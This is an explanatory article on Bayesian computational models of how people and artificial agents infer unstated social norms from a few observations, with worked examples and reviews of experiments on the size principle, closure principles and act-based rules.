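# Computational models of inferring social norms from sparse observations

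## The problem of learning an unstated rule from a few events

Social norm inference means working out a rule that a group follows but nobody has stated, as a newcomer to the group must do. Computational models describe this process mathematically, usually as computer programs. They use the few events a newcomer would see to calculate a degree of belief in each possible rule. Cognitive scientists build them to explain how adults and young children pick up norms so quickly, and AI researchers build them so that artificial agents can do the same. Most combine Bayesian inference, a method for revising degrees of belief using evidence, with a model of how people plan their actions.

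*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) illustrates the problem with a cafeteria in a foreign country. The cafeteria has only a handful of people in it, a tray-return station at the far end, and no sign on the walls about trays. One diner carries a tray across the room and returns it. A second leaves without returning theirs. A third then walks up to the second and loudly tells them off.

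Carrying a tray across the room takes effort, so the first diner presumably had a reason to do it. The reason could be a rule or a liking for tidy tables, and a newcomer who has seen only this can say little more than that both have become more likely. When the second diner walks out without returning a tray, a rule becomes less likely but is still quite possible, because people break rules, forget them, and sometimes don't know them (this diner may be a tourist too). The scolding makes a rule more likely again, since strangers rarely scold someone over a tray for no reason. Adults in Tan and Ong's experiment likewise believed less in a rule after seeing non-compliance, and more again after seeing enforcement.

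The three events still don't establish that there is a rule. The third diner might be a crank, or the employee who will have to clear the table. If there is a rule, it might require people to return trays or to leave the table as they found it, and it might apply only at lunchtime or only to regulars. All of these fit the three events. More observations would help, but nearly anything a newcomer could see has some chance of happening under several different rules and under no rule at all, so the models use degrees of belief.

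### What counts as a norm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for different members in different situations. Such rules are called prescriptive norms. A newcomer has to notice that a rule governs some behaviour, then infer what the rule is, whom it binds and when. Sanctions help with both. A sanction is any reaction that marks an act as a violation, from a frown to a punishment.

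Norms usually produce regularities in behaviour, so the two are easy to confuse. In their encyclopedia article *Norms*, Williams and Gibbs distinguish a norm, which is a shared standard of desirable behaviour, from a statistical average of what people do. A newcomer who sees nineteen of twenty diners return their trays knows the regularity, but not whether the twentieth did anything wrong. Researchers often call the regularity a "descriptive norm", and a Bayesian learner can learn that too. In the model of *Why Are There Descriptive Norms?*, the prior is a belief that some behaviour is regular, and the evidence is what other group members do. Tan and Ong set descriptive norms aside because people can learn them directly by observation.

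A personal preference can produce the same action as a norm, but a norm explains the behaviour of more people. One diner's love of tidy tables is weak evidence about the next diner, whereas a rule applies to everyone in the room, so an observer can combine evidence from different people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to artificial agents, proposing that they look for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain.

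A learner must also distinguish norms from physical limits. It can discover that a kitchen door is locked by pushing it, but an unlocked door that only staff may use will open for anybody. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can discover hidden rules in a simulated community. The agent can always carry out a forbidden move, and a public sanction follows. The agent therefore cannot infer what the community permits from what the environment allows. Li and colleagues also make observable sanctions part of their definition of a norm, which suits a test environment. The Stanford entry states only that social sanctions typically keep the regularities in place. This looser wording seems better for human cases, because a rule can hold in a cafeteria even if nobody has yet broken it in front of the newcomer.

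### Two demands on any account

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, set two minimum requirements for an explanation of how people learn whom a norm applies to. It must account for learning from one or a few cases, and for learning without explicit negative evidence, meaning instruction about whom the rule does not apply to. For example, "Adults can stay up late" contains only positive evidence, while "Adults can stay up late and children cannot" also contains negative evidence.

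Partington and colleagues give several reasons not to assume that someone simply tells the learner the rule. Outside the law, people rarely spell out a rule's full scope. Analyses of conversations between parents and young children find little explicit instruction about moral rules, and most of it is "no!" or "don't!". Yet children as young as three acquire a fairly subtle grasp of rules, sometimes after a single exposure. Partington and colleagues compare this with word learning, in which a child learns what "dog" means without anyone listing everything that is not a dog.

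Much the same demands apply to learning a norm's content as to learning its social scope. Nobody in the cafeteria says that leaving a newspaper behind is fine, and the scolding doesn't help the learner infer this. Although the scolding expresses disapproval of the second diner, it is positive evidence about the rule because it identifies a case that the rule covers.

Together, these demands mean that a newcomer cannot learn the rule by elimination. If a newcomer guesses that diners must clear away everything, including trays, newspapers and crumbs, every returned tray and every scolding about a tray will fit that guess. A learner who rejected hypotheses only because of counterexamples would never reject this overly broad rule. The learner needs some other reason to favour the narrower rule about trays within an event or two.

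Machines that enter human settings face the same difficulty. Li and colleagues describe a care robot in a residents' common room, where nobody has written down which routes disturb people or how the residents line up for snacks. A language model may know a great deal about queues in general, but its training text may not cover a local arrangement like this one. *Reading the Room* (2026) therefore treats the ability to identify and follow a community's norms as separate from knowledge of particular norms acquired in training.

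### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule states how a rational agent should revise a belief after an observation. Griffiths and Yuille (2011), in *Technical Introduction*, give a version that is convenient when there are only two hypotheses. Let $N$ be the hypothesis that the cafeteria has a norm of returning trays, $\neg N$ the hypothesis that it has none, and $d$ the observation. Then

$$\frac{P(N \mid d)}{P(\neg N \mid d)} = \frac{P(d \mid N)}{P(d \mid \neg N)} \times \frac{P(N)}{P(\neg N)}$$

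The fraction on the far right is the prior odds, which express belief before the evidence. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the norm exists than if it doesn't. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds, which express belief after the evidence.

In this example, which uses invented figures, the newcomer starts with odds of 1 to 1 that there is a norm of returning trays. Nine in ten diners return their trays if the norm exists, and three in ten do if it doesn't. A bystander who sees somebody leave a tray has a one in five chance of scolding them if the norm exists and a one in a hundred chance if it doesn't.

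| Event | Probability if norm | Probability if no norm | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Belief in the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First diner returns tray | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| Second diner leaves tray | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1/7 | 3 : 7 | 30% |
| Third diner scolds second | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | 60 : 7 | 90% |

Scolding is improbable on either hypothesis, but only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the result. Had the third diner kept quiet, the ratio would have been 0.8/0.99, or about 0.81, and belief would have fallen only from 30% to 26%. On these figures, it would take many silences to offset one reprimand.

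Griffiths and Yuille show how ordinary evidence accumulates by comparing a fair coin with one that lands heads 90% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the biased coin by 1.8, and ten heads in a row bring them to roughly 357 to 1. A newcomer who has seen only two or three events has too few observations to build confidence this way. They need an observation with a large likelihood ratio, or a prior that already favoured the correct hypothesis. The formula also shows that a learner can come to doubt a hypothesis without seeing a counterexample, because a hypothesis becomes less probable relative to any rival that made the observation more probable, even if the observation was consistent with both.

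The idea is the same with more than two candidate rules. The modeller specifies a hypothesis space, which is the set of rules the learner considers. The posterior probability of each rule is proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood.

### Planning problems and softmax choice

The figures in the table were assumed, but a model has to derive them. To derive the probability of an action, models usually start from an account of how people plan. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) represents a person's situation as a Markov decision problem, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, a causal model of how each action changes the state, and the resulting costs or rewards. In one of the paper's examples, golf, the state includes the ball's position and the current score, an action is a choice of club and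 shot, the causal model reflects uncertainty about where the ball will land, and every shot has a cost of 1. In the cafeteria, the state would be the locations of the diner and the tray, each step would have a small cost for effort, and the norm could be an extra cost for walking out with the tray still on the table.

As Ho and Griffiths (2021) point out in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, people do not always take the best action. Suppose a learner assumed that diners did, and that breaking the norm would be worse for them than walking to return a tray. The learner would then expect no diner to leave a tray behind if the norm existed. A single abandoned tray would reduce the probability of the norm to zero, and no amount of scolding observed afterwards could raise it.

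Modellers therefore assume that people choose better actions more often, with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, including what follows, and the sum runs over all available actions. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person gets closer to always picking the best action. This is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann choice. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes it as the most common way to allow for random departures from optimal decisions.

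The invented figures can be derived from costs. With $\beta = 1$, a diner returns the tray three times in ten if returning it is about 0.85 units worse than leaving it. A norm that makes leaving about 3 units worse raises the rate to nine in ten. Doubling $\beta$ with the same costs raises the likelihood ratio for a returned tray from 3 to about 6.4, and lowers the ratio for an abandoned one from 1/7 to about 1/69. A learner who thinks people choose carefully, and so assumes a higher $\beta$, will therefore draw much stronger conclusions from the same two diners.

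Inverse planning works backwards from an observed action to the goals, beliefs or constraints that would have made it a sensible plan. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) applies this method to norms. Its artificial agents treat one another as planners who know and follow the norms, so seeing an agent comply with a possible norm strengthens an observer's belief in it, and seeing a violation weakens that belief.

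A softmax choice model accounts only for random mistakes. Ho and Griffiths review a long line of research showing that people also depart from rational choice in systematic ways, and a learner who treats a systematic lapse as noise will be misled. If everybody who is late for work forgets to return their tray, a newcomer who watches at ten to nine will conclude that there is no norm.

### What such a model claims about the mind

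The models don't require a three-year-old, or a tourist with a tray, to calculate exponentials, which neither seems likely to do. The models specify the problem a mind faces, the information available, and the best solution given certain assumptions, which the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level of explanation. The mental steps that produce the answer belong to the algorithmic level. According to the entry on Bayesian models in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a successful computational-level model still constrains theories of those steps, since any proposed mechanism has to produce behaviour consistent with it.

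Critics worry that these models are too easy to fit, because a modeller who can choose the prior freely can accommodate a wide range of judgments after the fact. Defenders reply that a prior is a claim about what people bring to the task, which researchers can test by measuring it in the environment or running further experiments. That seems right, but a close match is stronger evidence when the modeller fixed the prior independently than when they tuned it to the same judgments the model predicts. There is also older evidence that people neglect base rates when they judge probabilities explicitly. Defenders reply that Bayesian models mostly concern other tasks, such as deciding whether an object belongs to a category, and that even where people deviate from the rational solution, comparing their judgments with it helps researchers see how.

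Models of norm learning come from two bodies of Bayesian work. Bayesian concept learning infers which set a few examples were drawn from, as when a child hears "dog" applied to some animals and has to decide how far the word extends. For norms, the examples are violations and each candidate rule corresponds to a set of forbidden acts, which fits a newcomer who hears that something is against the rules. When the newcomer can only watch, Bayesian theory of mind is a better fit, because it infers the mental states behind what a person does. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) infer an actor's beliefs, desires and percepts jointly from the way the actor moves through a small space, by inverting a model of rational planning. Both methods require the modeller to write down the candidate rules before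 any observations are made.

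## Choosing how to represent the candidate rules

A modeller must decide how to represent the candidate rules before writing them down. For example, a modeller can write the rule that park visitors must not walk on the grass in at least four ways, and the choice affects what a learner can later infer.

The simplest representation is a yes/no variable, like $N$ in the cafeteria example, for whether the park has the rule. This is enough when the only question is whether a known rule is in force. But the variable doesn't describe what the rule covers, so the modeller has to supply the probability of every action with and without the rule. A learner who becomes certain of $N$ also can't use it to infer what is allowed in the flower beds or on the lawn across the road.

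A set of forbidden acts or states has more content. If the park is a grid, the rule becomes a list of squares that visitors must not occupy. Such a list can capture any boundary, but it doesn't include why those squares belong together, so learning about one lawn doesn't help with the next. It also omits how a person got there, so a visitor knocked onto the lawn by a cyclist counts as a violator. A set of this kind can't express duties with deadlines unless each state includes a record of the past, because whether a diner has failed to return a tray depends on what happened earlier.

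A logical rule replaces the list with a condition, "if a square is grass, don't step on it." The rule then applies to lawns the learner has never seen, and it can have exceptions, such as one for gardeners. But the learner has to build rules from a fixed vocabulary, so it cannot form this one without a term for grass. The rule also only sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, so it cannot represent trampling a newly seeded lawn as worse than cutting a corner.

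The fourth option is to subtract a cost from the walker's reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - c \cdot \mathbf{1}[s' \text{ is on grass}]$$

The last factor is 1 when the step ends on grass and 0 otherwise. A cost can express how much a rule matters. With $c = 5$, a visitor crosses the lawn only if doing so is worth more than 5 units, perhaps to reach an injured child. But mud with a cost of 5 would produce the same detours, even though nobody is entitled to scold a person for getting muddy. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants read that purple berries are poisonous to an invented people called Glerks, then rated separately whether eating the berries is unsafe, whether it is forbidden, and whether Glerks are punished for it. A model with a single cost has to represent all three judgments with one number.

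Modellers can combine these forms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, define a norm as a function $v$ that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. A logical rule determines the value of $v$, and each norm has a violation cost $C(v)$. The agent's reward, slightly rearranged, is

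$$R' = R - \sum_{v} P(v \mid h)\, C(v)\, v(h)$$

where $P(v \mid h)$ is the agent's belief in the norm after history $h$. A rule that the agent half believes in therefore deters it half as much. In their simulated orchard an apple is worth 1 and breaking a prohibition costs 1, so an agent certain that it must not take a particular apple gains nothing by taking it.

### Prohibitions and obligations in logical form

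Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan write a prohibition as a pair, $\langle \text{Prohib}, \text{Post} \rangle$. Prohib picks out a type of action, and Post is a condition on the state that results. An agent violates the prohibition when it takes an action of that type and Post is then true. Their own example forbids agent $m$ to move to a square $c$ that holds apples and lies in somebody else's territory. The park rule has the same shape:

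$$\text{Prohib} = \text{Move}(m, c), \qquad \text{Post} = \text{Grass}(c)$$

Both parts have to hold, which clears the visitor knocked over by the cyclist, who ended up on the grass without making the move.

An obligation has three parts, $\langle \text{Pre}, \text{Post}, \tau \rangle$: a trigger, a state to bring about, and the number of time steps allowed. An agent violates it if Pre becomes true and Post then stays false for all $\tau$ steps. In the orchard, an agent who looks like a cleaner and finds the river more than 30% polluted must have cleaned it within 20 steps. For the cafeteria, one could write

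$$\text{Pre} = \text{Finished}(m) \wedge \text{OnTable}(\text{tray}_m), \quad \text{Post} = \text{Returned}(\text{tray}_m), \quad \tau = 60$$

The 60-step deadline is awkward because the rule diners follow is presumably "before you leave", not "within sixty steps". A prohibition comes closer, with Exit($m$) as the action and OnTable($\text{tray}_m$) as the outcome. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that the distinction isn't fundamental, since either type of rule can be rewritten as the other by negating the effects. The two tray rules still differ, though, because a diner who lingers for an hour over an empty cup breaks the deadline but not the prohibition. A newcomer who sees the staff ignore such a diner therefore has some evidence about which rule is in force.

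### Why short rules start ahead

The number of possible logical rules grows quickly as rules are allowed more conditions. Suppose the learner can describe a square by ten yes/no features (grass, wet, fenced and so on), and a rule may require any feature to be present or absent. There are 20 rules with one condition, 180 with two and 960 with three. With any number of conditions, including none, the total is $3^{10}$, or 59,049. Many of these rules will fit two or three observations equally well.

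One remedy is a prior that favours short rules. A grammar provides one, so the modeller doesn't have to rank the rules by hand. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) used a grammar this way in their rational rules model of how people learn categories. The grammar builds each rule through a series of random choices, and the rule's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices. Longer rules need more choices, so they are usually less probable.

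For example, suppose a toy grammar for the park picks one of the 20 possible conditions at random, then stops with probability 1/2 or adds another condition in the same way. "Don't step on grass" has probability 1/20 × 1/2, or 1/40. "Don't step on wet grass" has two conditions, so generating them in a given order has probability 1/40 × 1/40, or 1/1,600. Either order produces the same rule, so its total probability is 1/800. The shorter rule is therefore 20 times more probable before the learner sees any evidence. The learner will still come to prefer the longer rule if enough people walk on dry grass without complaint.

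Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not use this preference. They generated 68 candidate norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations) and gave each a prior probability of 0.05. The candidates include 21 versions of a rule about cleaning the river, one for each combination of seven pollution levels and three roles. Because the prior treats the norms as independent, a learner starts out 66% confident that at least one of these versions holds. With three pollution levels, the figure would have been 37%. A flat prior therefore makes the learner's expectations depend on the number of pollution levels, which a modeller probably wouldn't choose deliberately.

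The evidence that people favour short rules also differs between children and adults. In *Active inductive inference in children and adults* (2023), 54 children with a mean age of about nine and 50 adults tested and guessed at hidden causal rules, and the children's guesses were substantially more complex. This could mean that children penalise length less, or that they search for candidates differently. The rules were causal rather than social, so the result is only a reason not to assume that a length penalty fitted to adults also applies to children. A learner could instead use earlier rules to form a general expectation about how long rules are, known as an overhypothesis.

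### Acts that no rule covers

Any list of rules leaves out most of what a person could do, so a learner needs a default for the acts it doesn't cover. Philosophers call this default a closure principle. The natural liberty principle permits any act that no rule forbids, while the residual prohibition principle forbids any act that no rule permits. The formula for $R'$ above builds in natural liberty, because an act that violates no norm incurs no penalty.

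People don't always use that default. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, taught adults two rules about mice on a farm with coloured barns. Some learned that mice may enter the red barn and the yellow barn, and others that mice may not enter either. When asked whether a mouse may enter the green barn, those taught permissions tended to answer no, and those taught prohibitions tended to answer yes.

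Nichols and Gaus had predicted this from the idea that learners expect a teacher to know the rules and choose informative examples. The examples are informative even if the teacher picks two true prohibitions at random. If only the red and yellow barns are off limits, the teacher can pick no other pair. If the green barn is off limits too, the chance of picking red and yellow is one in three. Hearing about red and yellow therefore favours an open green barn by 3 to 1. By the same arithmetic, two permissions favour a closed one. One participant gave a similar explanation, saying that if the green barn had been off limits, there would have been a rule about it.

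The inference from prohibitions to liberty appears to be the more robust of the two. In the first experiment in *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017), which had 114 participants, only those taught prohibitions differed reliably from chance. A later group taught a mixture of permissions and prohibitions still leaned towards liberty. *Unspoken Rules* found the same bias, but people were less ready to assume that an unmentioned act was permitted if it could cause harm.

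In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the barn experiment with 80 adults and taught another 40 a new lesson, that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns. Everyone rated how permissible, how forbidden and how obligatory visiting the green barn was, each on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 meant fully.

| Rules taught | Permissible | Forbidden | Obligatory |
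|---|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Two obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

No lesson led adults to infer a new obligation. Stegall and colleagues interpret the bottom row as evidence of natural liberty, but this is only partly convincing. The rating for "forbidden" was reliably below the midpoint of 3.5, but the rating for "permissible" was not reliably above it, and answers varied widely.

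The children they tested, aged four to six, were more restrictive in some cases, though these results cover only 103 of a planned 120 children. After two obligations, 23 of 33 children said it was not okay for a mouse to enter the green barn. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay, and older children were more likely to say so. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), which tested 120 children of the same ages, also found that children taught prohibitions remained restrictive until age five.

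A model of human learners should therefore treat the closure principle as something to infer rather than fixing one in advance. Nichols does this in his book *Rational Rules*, which gives a statistical account of how people come to believe in liberty. The barn experiments are also limited as evidence about newcomers, because their participants knew that someone was teaching them the rules. In the cafeteria, the diner who scolds isn't choosing an informative example, and the lack of any complaint about newspapers may only mean that nobody has left one behind.

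### Symbols or sentences

Formal rules of this kind have become less popular in machine learning. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan defend them because people combine norms, extend them to new cases, explain them to others and argue about them, all of which would be hard if norms had no language-like structure. But they think some practices and rituals may be better represented as habits or skills.

A norm could also be an ordinary sentence, with a large language model judging whether each action complies. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest this possibility but don't test it. The formal rule covers only Move($m$, $c$), so it doesn't apply to someone already sitting on the lawn, and the modeller would have to add sitting, lying and pushing a pram one at a time. A language model can instead draw on considerable background knowledge about what such rules are for.

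The same knowledge is a drawback when the task is to learn a local rule from two or three events. If a language model labels picnics as forbidden, it is hard to tell whether that label comes from the events in this park or from training text about parks in general. A formal rule gives the same result each time, and a modeller can inspect the prior behind it. Inverse planning would also be slow with a language model, because computing a likelihood means checking each candidate rule against many actions the person could have taken, and every check would require a call to the model.

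Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan mention a middle course, in which a language model translates sentences into formal rules or supplies the prior over them. This seems the most promising option when evidence is sparse, because common knowledge about lawns enters as a prior that later observations can overturn. However, if the model mistranslates a sentence, the learner will evaluate the wrong rule, even if its inference is otherwise sound.

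### Rules the learner cannot consider

A rule missing from the hypothesis space has a prior of zero, so no evidence can raise its posterior probability. The learner will instead favor the available candidate that best fits the observations, and further observations can increase the probability it assigns to that incorrect rule.

Suppose the park's rule is to keep off wet grass, but the learner considers only "keep off the grass" and "no rule". It expects one visitor in ten to cross the lawn if the rule is "keep off the grass" and seven in ten if there is no rule. Half the days are wet, and one visitor in ten crosses when the grass is wet and seven in ten when it is dry. Of 100 visitors, about 40 will cross. Each crossing multiplies the odds in favour of "no rule" by 7, and each detour divides them by 3. Starting from even odds, the learner finishes at roughly 150,000 to 1 in favour of "no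 rule", so it crosses the lawn even when the grass is wet, which breaks the actual rule.

A larger space of candidate rules is less likely to omit the correct one, but more of its rules will fit the same few events, so the prior matters more. A modeller can also assign some probability to "a rule I haven't thought of", though it is hard to estimate how likely any observation would be under a rule that nobody has specified.

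## Learning from labelled violations

The simplest evidence a newcomer can get about a norm is an act that someone labels a violation. "That's against the rule" leaves little doubt that there is a rule and that this act breaks it. Partington and colleagues describe such labels as perhaps the clearest evidence about whom a norm covers, and the labels are equally direct evidence about what it covers. But a label doesn't show how far the rule extends. A child who drops a toy on the stairs and hears "no!" may have broken a rule against dropping toys there, dropping anything there, or letting toys lie there.

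### The size principle

A learner can still prefer the narrower rule if it assumes that somebody picked the examples at random from all the cases the rule forbids. Write $|h|$ for the number of cases that rule $h$ covers. Each case then has a probability of $1/|h|$ of being the one picked, and $n$ independent picks give

$$P(d \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

if the rule covers all $n$ examples, and zero if it misses any of them. For a narrow rule $A$ and a wide rule $B$ that both cover every example, the likelihood ratio is

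$$\frac{P(d \mid A)}{P(d \mid B)} = \left(\frac{|B|}{|A|}\right)^n$$

This is the size principle. The narrower rule gains with every consistent example, and its advantage grows exponentially with $n$.

In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, the philosopher Joshua May (2023) explains the idea with dice. A friend has dice with between 6 and 10 sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times. Every roll comes up below 6. Any of the dice could produce this result, but the chance is only one in 4,096 with a ten-sided die, compared with about one in nine with a six-sided die. If the friend has one die of each size, the probabilities are as follows.

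| Rolls, all below 6 | Six-sided against ten-sided | Probability of the six-sided die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.7 : 1 | 26% |
| 3 | 4.6 : 1 | 39% |
| 12 | 459 : 1 | 83% |

Children seem to reason in a similar way about words. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, describes a study of three- and four-year-olds. Those who heard a new word applied to one Dalmatian extended it to dogs in general, while those who heard it applied to three Dalmatians used it only for Dalmatians. Three Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog". Even one Dalmatian slightly favours the narrow meaning, so the children who extended the word must have started with a prior that favoured "dog", which two more examples were enough to overturn.

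### Causing an outcome and letting it happen

Lopez also co-authored *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), the best-known application of the size principle to norms. Nichols and colleagues wanted to explain why people draw distinctions that a utilitarian would not. A utilitarian rule about theft would require people to keep the total amount of theft low. Most people instead understand "don't steal" as a rule about their own conduct, which they can follow without doing anything about thefts by others.

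Ordinary rules are act-based, meaning they forbid producing an outcome but not allowing it to occur or persist. An outcome-based rule (called consequence-based in some of the literature) forbids both. The two are nested, because anyone who breaks the act-based version also breaks the outcome-based one. If every violation a learner hears about is a case of someone producing the outcome, the size principle favours the act-based rule.

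Suppose a nursery has 20 kinds of incident involving toys on the stairs. In ten of them a child puts a toy there, and in the other ten a child walks past a toy and leaves it there. The act-based rule covers only the first ten, while the outcome-based rule covers all 20, so each labelled case of putting a toy on the stairs doubles the odds in favour of the act-based rule. A learner who starts at even odds gives the act-based rule a probability of 67% after one example, 89% after three and 97% after five. If a child were then reprimanded just for walking past a toy, that probability would fall to zero.

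The figures depend heavily on how the modeller counts omissions, which have no natural unit. A child makes a mess on particular occasions but fails to clear one up almost continuously. If the modeller counted 90 ways of leaving a toy there instead of ten, the outcome-based rule would cover 100 cases, and one labelled act would multiply the odds by ten. A modeller can therefore make the size principle look weak or strong by dividing omissions differently.

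Nichols and colleagues' account also works only if most of the examples children hear are cases of doing. May reports that everyday experience and a corpus of recorded conversations support this, since adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. He describes a parallel account of the distinction between intended harms and foreseen side effects. A child might deliberately make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or might set off the fire alarm knowing the noise will make the classmate cry. The intended cases are a subset of the foreseen ones, so examples of only intended harm favour the narrower rule.

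Lopez's example is harder to fit into this scheme. She suggests that adults may scold a child more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for refusing to share, and that a few such episodes could teach the distinction between acts and omissions. But if the adult scolds in both cases, both are violations, and the purely act-based rule is false. The child could instead learn that one violation is worse than the other. A rule represented only as a set of cases can't capture this, so the learner would also need to represent how serious each violation is.

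### Why one example was enough

If the two rules are of similar size, one labelled violation should produce only a mild preference between them. But *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 work inferred an act-based rule after a single example in which somebody intentionally caused the outcome. In the Dalmatian case, by contrast, children kept the wide reading after one example. Either the participants thought the outcome-based rule was much larger, or they expected act-based rules before seeing any evidence.

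Ayars and Nichols favour prior expectation, which they trace to the rules people have already met. Most of those rules are act-based, they argue, so people form an overhypothesis (the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term) that rules are typically act-based. This overhypothesis then serves as the prior for the next rule they learn.

A standard calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a learner starts by treating every proportion of act-based rules as equally likely, then learns $a$ act-based rules and $b$ outcome-based ones. The odds that the next rule is act-based are $(a+1):(b+1)$. If one labelled act in the nursery teaches the learner's first rule, it doubles those odds from $1:1$ to $2:1$.

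| Rules learned earlier | Odds of act-based before the example | Belief in act-based after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 1 | 67% |
| 3 act-based | 4 : 1 | 89% |
| 1 outcome-based | 1 : 2 | 50% |
| 3 outcome-based | 1 : 4 | 33% |
| 90 act-based, 10 outcome-based | 91 : 11 | 94% |
| The same 100, then 3 outcome-based | 91 : 14 | 93% |

Ayars and Nichols tested whether rules learned in the laboratory would shift people's expectations in this direction. In their first study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three outcome-based rules, followed by a new rule. Those who had learned outcome-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In the second study, participants learned either one or three outcome-based rules before the new rule, and those who had learned three were more likely to think it prohibited allowing the outcome.

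Participants who had just given the same answer three times may simply have repeated it. The third study partly addresses this concern because it used a subtler manipulation and a different distinction. Before learning a new rule, participants read examples of either laws against intentional acts or strict-liability laws, which a person can break by accident. Those who read the strict-liability laws were more likely to think the new rule also covered accidents.

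The last two rows of the table raise a problem that these results don't resolve. If people expect act-based rules because they have met a great many of them, three more should barely change that expectation, and in the table the difference is one percentage point. Any clear shift after three rules would suggest that participants treated the rules in the experiment as a separate family with its own character. That would be sensible, since tax law and table manners differ in whether they excuse accidents. But a modeller would then need at least two levels of overhypothesis, one about rules in general and another about the rules of the place the learner has just entered.

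The participants in these experiments on act-based rules were adults with decades of experience of rules. The results therefore show that expectations about rules respond to evidence, but not how children first come to have them. The only children in the evidence discussed so far were learning a word for Dalmatians rather than a rule.

### An innate moral grammar

The main rival explanation is that people are born expecting rules of a certain form. Moral nativists, who defend it, model their theory on Noam Chomsky's account of language. In *Elements of Moral Cognition*, Mikhail (2011) proposes that a normal person's moral knowledge consists partly of a "moral grammar", a complex and largely unconscious system of rules, concepts and principles.

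Lopez explains that much of the evidence comes from the trolley problems. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five, but may not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Their answers follow the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. A person applying the doctrine has to keep track of ends, means, side effects and wrongs such as battery, and nativists find it implausible that anybody teaches children to do this. Mikhail concludes in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* that each person must have unconscious knowledge that goes well beyond what they have been taught.

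Nichols and colleagues dispute the last step, because the size principle lets a learner learn more from sparse examples than elimination would. Their reply works for the distinction between doing and allowing if the learner already has both rules in its hypothesis space. It does less to explain how the learner came to consider those rules.

The overhypothesis experiments bear on the dispute only indirectly. Paladino (2023), in a review of Nichols's book *Rational Rules*, concludes that a bias acquired this way would be a flexible assumption rather than an innate constraint. But flexibility wouldn't show that the bias was acquired, because an innate bias could be flexible too. A commenter on Lopez's post made a similar point, citing the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, who objects to the assumption that innate structures can't change. Even if babies began life with odds of 10 to 1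 in favour of act-based rules, an experiment could still shift those odds in adulthood. Ayars and Nichols conclude only that the bias might be acquired.

Comparing learners who have met different rules would give better evidence. On the overhypothesis account, children who have met few rules should need more examples before they settle on the act-based reading, and children raised with many outcome-based rules should tend to favour the outcome-based reading. A nativist would expect the bias to appear early and to vary less with upbringing. The overhypothesis account also depends on the size principle at the start, because children must learn their earliest act-based rules before those rules can create the bias.

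### Who picks the examples

Everything so far assumes strong sampling, in which the examples come from the rule's own cases. Under weak sampling, somebody picks an act without regard to the rule and then says whether it is a violation. If there are $|U|$ acts to pick from, each has a probability of $1/|U|$ whichever rule is in force. For any two rules that cover all $n$ labelled violations,

$$\frac{P(d \mid A)}{P(d \mid B)} = \frac{(1/|U|)^n}{(1/|U|)^n} = 1$$

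The learner can still discard rules that contradict a label, but when two rules fit every label, it has no basis for preferring the narrower one, whether it has seen one example or twelve.

In the laboratory, adults behave as if they assume something close to strong sampling, at least when an experimenter has visibly selected the cases. When Partington and colleagues labelled four violations, all by members of one group, adults were more likely to confine the rule to that group if it was a small part of the population. A learner who assumed weak sampling would have had no reason to consider the group's size.

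A parent who says "no!" when something happens doesn't fit neatly into either strong or weak sampling. The child acts for its own reasons, and the parent objects to some of those acts rather than choosing examples from a list of forbidden ones. This resembles weak sampling. Yet if the learner considers only the events that drew a "no!", all of them are cases of the rule, because the parent's reaction has filtered out the rest. The size principle then applies again, but the size of a rule now depends on how often acts of each kind would draw an objection, rather than on the number of acts it covers.

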